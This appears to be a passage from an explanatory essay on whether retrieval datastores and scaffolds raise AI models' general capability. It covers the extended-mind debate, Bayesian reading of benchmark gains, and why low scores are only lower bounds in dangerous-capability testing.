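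*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports 90%, but for only 19 models and five benchmarks. In a slightly wider set of tests, scores on the programming test HumanEval had almost no correlation (0.04) with scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. That correlation may be based on as few as five models, so it is weak evidence that the two tests measure separate abilities.

Finding a common factor in test scores does not show what causes it. Ilić and Gignac also found that models' abilities correlated closely with the computation used to train them, which fits the view that scale matters, but better training data could also raise every score. The factor is general only across the kinds of test included, just as, in Chollet's example, even a very fit person is not adapted to the surface of Venus. The choice of method matters too. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) reports that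 structural and predictive tests of validity give conflicting results for benchmarks of economically useful work.

These studies compare different models, while adding a scaffold or datastore changes what one model can do. Children with large vocabularies may tend to be good at arithmetic, but drilling a child in vocabulary would probably not improve their arithmetic. To learn whether a scaffold or datastore acts like general ability, researchers have to add it to a model and measure the effect on many tests.

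Datastores seem to help with many kinds of task, but unevenly. CompactDS helped on every benchmark its developers tried, but the trillion-token datastore helped much more with factual questions than with exams, and Singh and colleagues found almost no effect on school mathematics. An increase in general ability should also have improved the mathematics, so much of the gain probably comes from access to facts.

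The effect of a scaffold also depends on the task. The summaries helped a medical agent that had struggled with long browser tasks, but made no clear difference to short calculations. The PRO-LONG log helped more widely, in both the ARC-AGI-3 games and NetHack, although both are games in which a player's history matters.

A small model can also match a large one on one test and do much worse on another. Qwen3.8-27B matched Claude Fable 5 on programming but fell far behind it on the ARC-AGI-3 games, which suggests that its programming score did not reflect equal general capability.

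### Whose intelligence is it?

Even a gain across many tests doesn't settle whether to credit the model or the whole system. *The Extended Mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998), which predates today's language models, makes an influential argument for crediting the system. It imagines two people going to the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in a notebook he carries everywhere.

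Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto's notebook does for him what memory does for Inga. We say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it, so we should say the same of Otto before he opened his notebook. Anyone who disagrees has to name a relevant difference other than that Otto's information is outside his skull. By the same reasoning, it would be arbitrary to say that a large model knows a date stored in its parameters but a small system that reliably finds the date in its datastore does not.

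Clark and Chalmers do not extend the argument to every source of information. Otto's notebook counts as part of his mind because he rarely acts without it when it is relevant, can reach it easily and trusts it automatically. He also once accepted what he wrote there, though they are less sure that this is necessary. A guidebook he consulted once would be a much weaker case, and the Internet would probably not qualify for most people. A fixed datastore that a system searches for every question is closer to the notebook than an occasional web search is. The PRO-LONG log is closer still, because the system's own play produced it. In retrieval, however, automatic trust also lets a misleading passage spoil a correct answer.

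In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa object that being connected to a mind does not make a thing part of it. They joke that, on Clark's view, a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. Nerves connect to the muscles they control without being part of them. Counting the notebook as part of Otto's mind would require an account of what makes a process cognitive. They propose that a cognitive process must involve content whose meaning, unlike that of written words, does not come from social convention.

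Requiring cognitive states to have meaning of their own would exclude the text in a datastore, but it might exclude the model too, because it is disputable whether a language model's internal states have such meaning. Adams and Aizawa admit that psychology has no established theory of what counts as cognitive. In *Cognitive Spread*, Zed Adams and Maher deny that the case for the extended mind rests on the mistake Adams and Aizawa allege, and they would ask whether the system as a whole takes responsibility for what it means.

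Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) later tested the idea on a system with retrieval in *ChatGPT, extended*. They connected GPT-3.5 to a datastore of 58 of Clark's publications, called the result Digital Andy, and concluded that it does not qualify as an extended system. GPT-3.5 already seemed to have learned much of Clark's work, so it did not depend on the datastore as Otto depends on his notebook. The application around the model also started every search, whereas Otto decides for himself to open the notebook. A small model that starts its own searches for facts it never learned would avoid both problems. The paper's conclusion therefore applies to Digital Andy's design more than to retrieval in general.

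There is also a reason to credit the model alone, which is that only the model remains when the help is missing or unsuitable. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence as matching or exceeding the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides these into ten abilities taken from a leading theory of human intelligence, including reasoning, visual processing and long-term memory, each weighted at 10%. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, but both scored zero for storing new long-term memories. These scores date from 2025 and should not be applied to current models.

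Hendrycks and colleagues argue that workarounds, which they call "capability contortions", can hide such gaps. A long context lets a model work with a whole codebase, but it takes a lot of computation, can overload the model's attention, and does not scale to weeks of experience. Search makes up for a model's unreliable recall but does not give it a lasting memory of its own experiences. People may mistake the system's success for general ability and be surprised when it fails. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine, whose weakest part limits its power.

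The equal weights are debatable. *From Checklists to Clusters* (2025) points out that a system with 90% on speed and 0% on memory storage would still earn nine points for its speed, even though it might lack something essential to general intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues accept part of this criticism and recommend publishing all ten scores with the total.

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a real long-term memory might be a module that keeps adjusting the model's parameters. It is not obvious why a memory stored in a searchable file should count for less if it lasted as long and worked as well. Their better argument is that present substitutes work less well, which is a factual claim that newer systems could overturn. PRO-LONG goes some way toward overturning it, though playing a game is much less varied than weeks of office work.

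For many users, it makes no difference whether a correct answer is owed to the model or to the retrieved context. Clients rarely ask how much of an accountant's work the spreadsheet did, as long as the accounts are right. *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025) describes combining people with outside tools as part of human nature. Even Chollet agrees that performance on a task is the right measure when that task is all one wants done.

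The credit for a score achieved with retrieved context belongs to the whole system, not just the model. This distinction matters in practice when conditions change. When DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, a person placed its stones on the board. Together they played at a champion's level, but a team preparing for a match without computers would need to know which of them chose the moves. Similarly, a company whose documents are not in the datastore needs to know what the model can do without retrieving them.

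### How far a gain should change a reader's mind

Bayes' rule shows how much a result should change a belief. A reader might start out thinking that a system's gain is equally likely to come from general capability or from tuning to the test. To apply the rule, the reader multiplies the probability of each explanation by how likely the result would be if that explanation were true, then rescales the two products so that they add to one.

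Tuning also predicts a gain on the test the developers tuned for, so such a gain is weak evidence. With illustrative values of 0.8 for general capability and 0.6 for tuning, belief in general capability becomes

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.57.

A gain on a held-out test is much more informative because tuning rarely produces one. The table shows each result separately for this reader and for a sceptic who starts at 0.10.

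| Result | Probability if general capability | Probability if tuning | Belief, starting at 0.50 | Belief, starting at 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain on the tuned test | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Gain on a held-out test | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| No gain on a held-out test | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.04 |

Selective publication can weaken the evidence further. If developers try many versions and publish only the ones that score well, readers are almost certain to see a gain whichever explanation is true, so a published gain should barely change how likely they think each explanation is.

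Held-out tests also cannot rule out some explanations for a gain. If a loop works because it lets the model write more, the gain should carry over to new problems of the same kind. If general capability and extra computation each predict a held-out gain with probability 0.7, observing the gain does not favor either explanation. A comparison with equal computation could help distinguish them. Leaked answers could also explain the gain if the system can find the held-out questions on the web.

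### Why a low score does not rule an ability out

A low score also does not prove that a model lacks an ability. Cronbach and Meehl observe that low scores on a mathematics test mean something different if students often misread the questions. Similarly, Smart and colleagues found that GPT-3.5, with its standard instructions, replied that it did not know "wideware", a term from Clark's work. When they told it to impersonate Clark, it explained the term correctly without any retrieval. They recorded only one answer in each condition, so the difference may be partly due to chance. In a larger example, GPT-6 Astra's score on the ARC-AGI-3 games jumped when its scaffold kept more of its history.

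A score is best treated as a lower bound on what a model could do with better help. This holds only if the model's successes are genuine, since leaked answers can make the bound too high.

This matters most to people who test for dangerous capabilities, such as helping to make a biological weapon or attack a power grid. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has such a capability, and that a model without it would fail the test 99% of the time. If a weak scaffold makes even a capable model fail half the time, one failure should lower the tester's estimate only to about 34%. With a scaffold good enough that a capable model fails only 10% of the time, one failure should lower it to about 9%.

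A model can also pose a serious risk even after it fails a test repeatedly. If it succeeds on 14% of independent attempts, it has about a 5% chance of failing 20 times in a row. Someone who then made ten attempts with it would have a 78% chance of at least one success. A better scaffold developed after the test could raise that chance.

A system does not need general intelligence to be dangerous. Hendrycks and colleagues note that AI able to create a pandemic pathogen or carry out a major cyberattack could arrive before AGI. A datastore or specialised training might make a model dangerous at one task even if the improvement is not evidence of general capability. Safety testers should therefore give a model the best documents, scaffold and training that a determined user could add, even though this would make its score a poor measure of intelligence.
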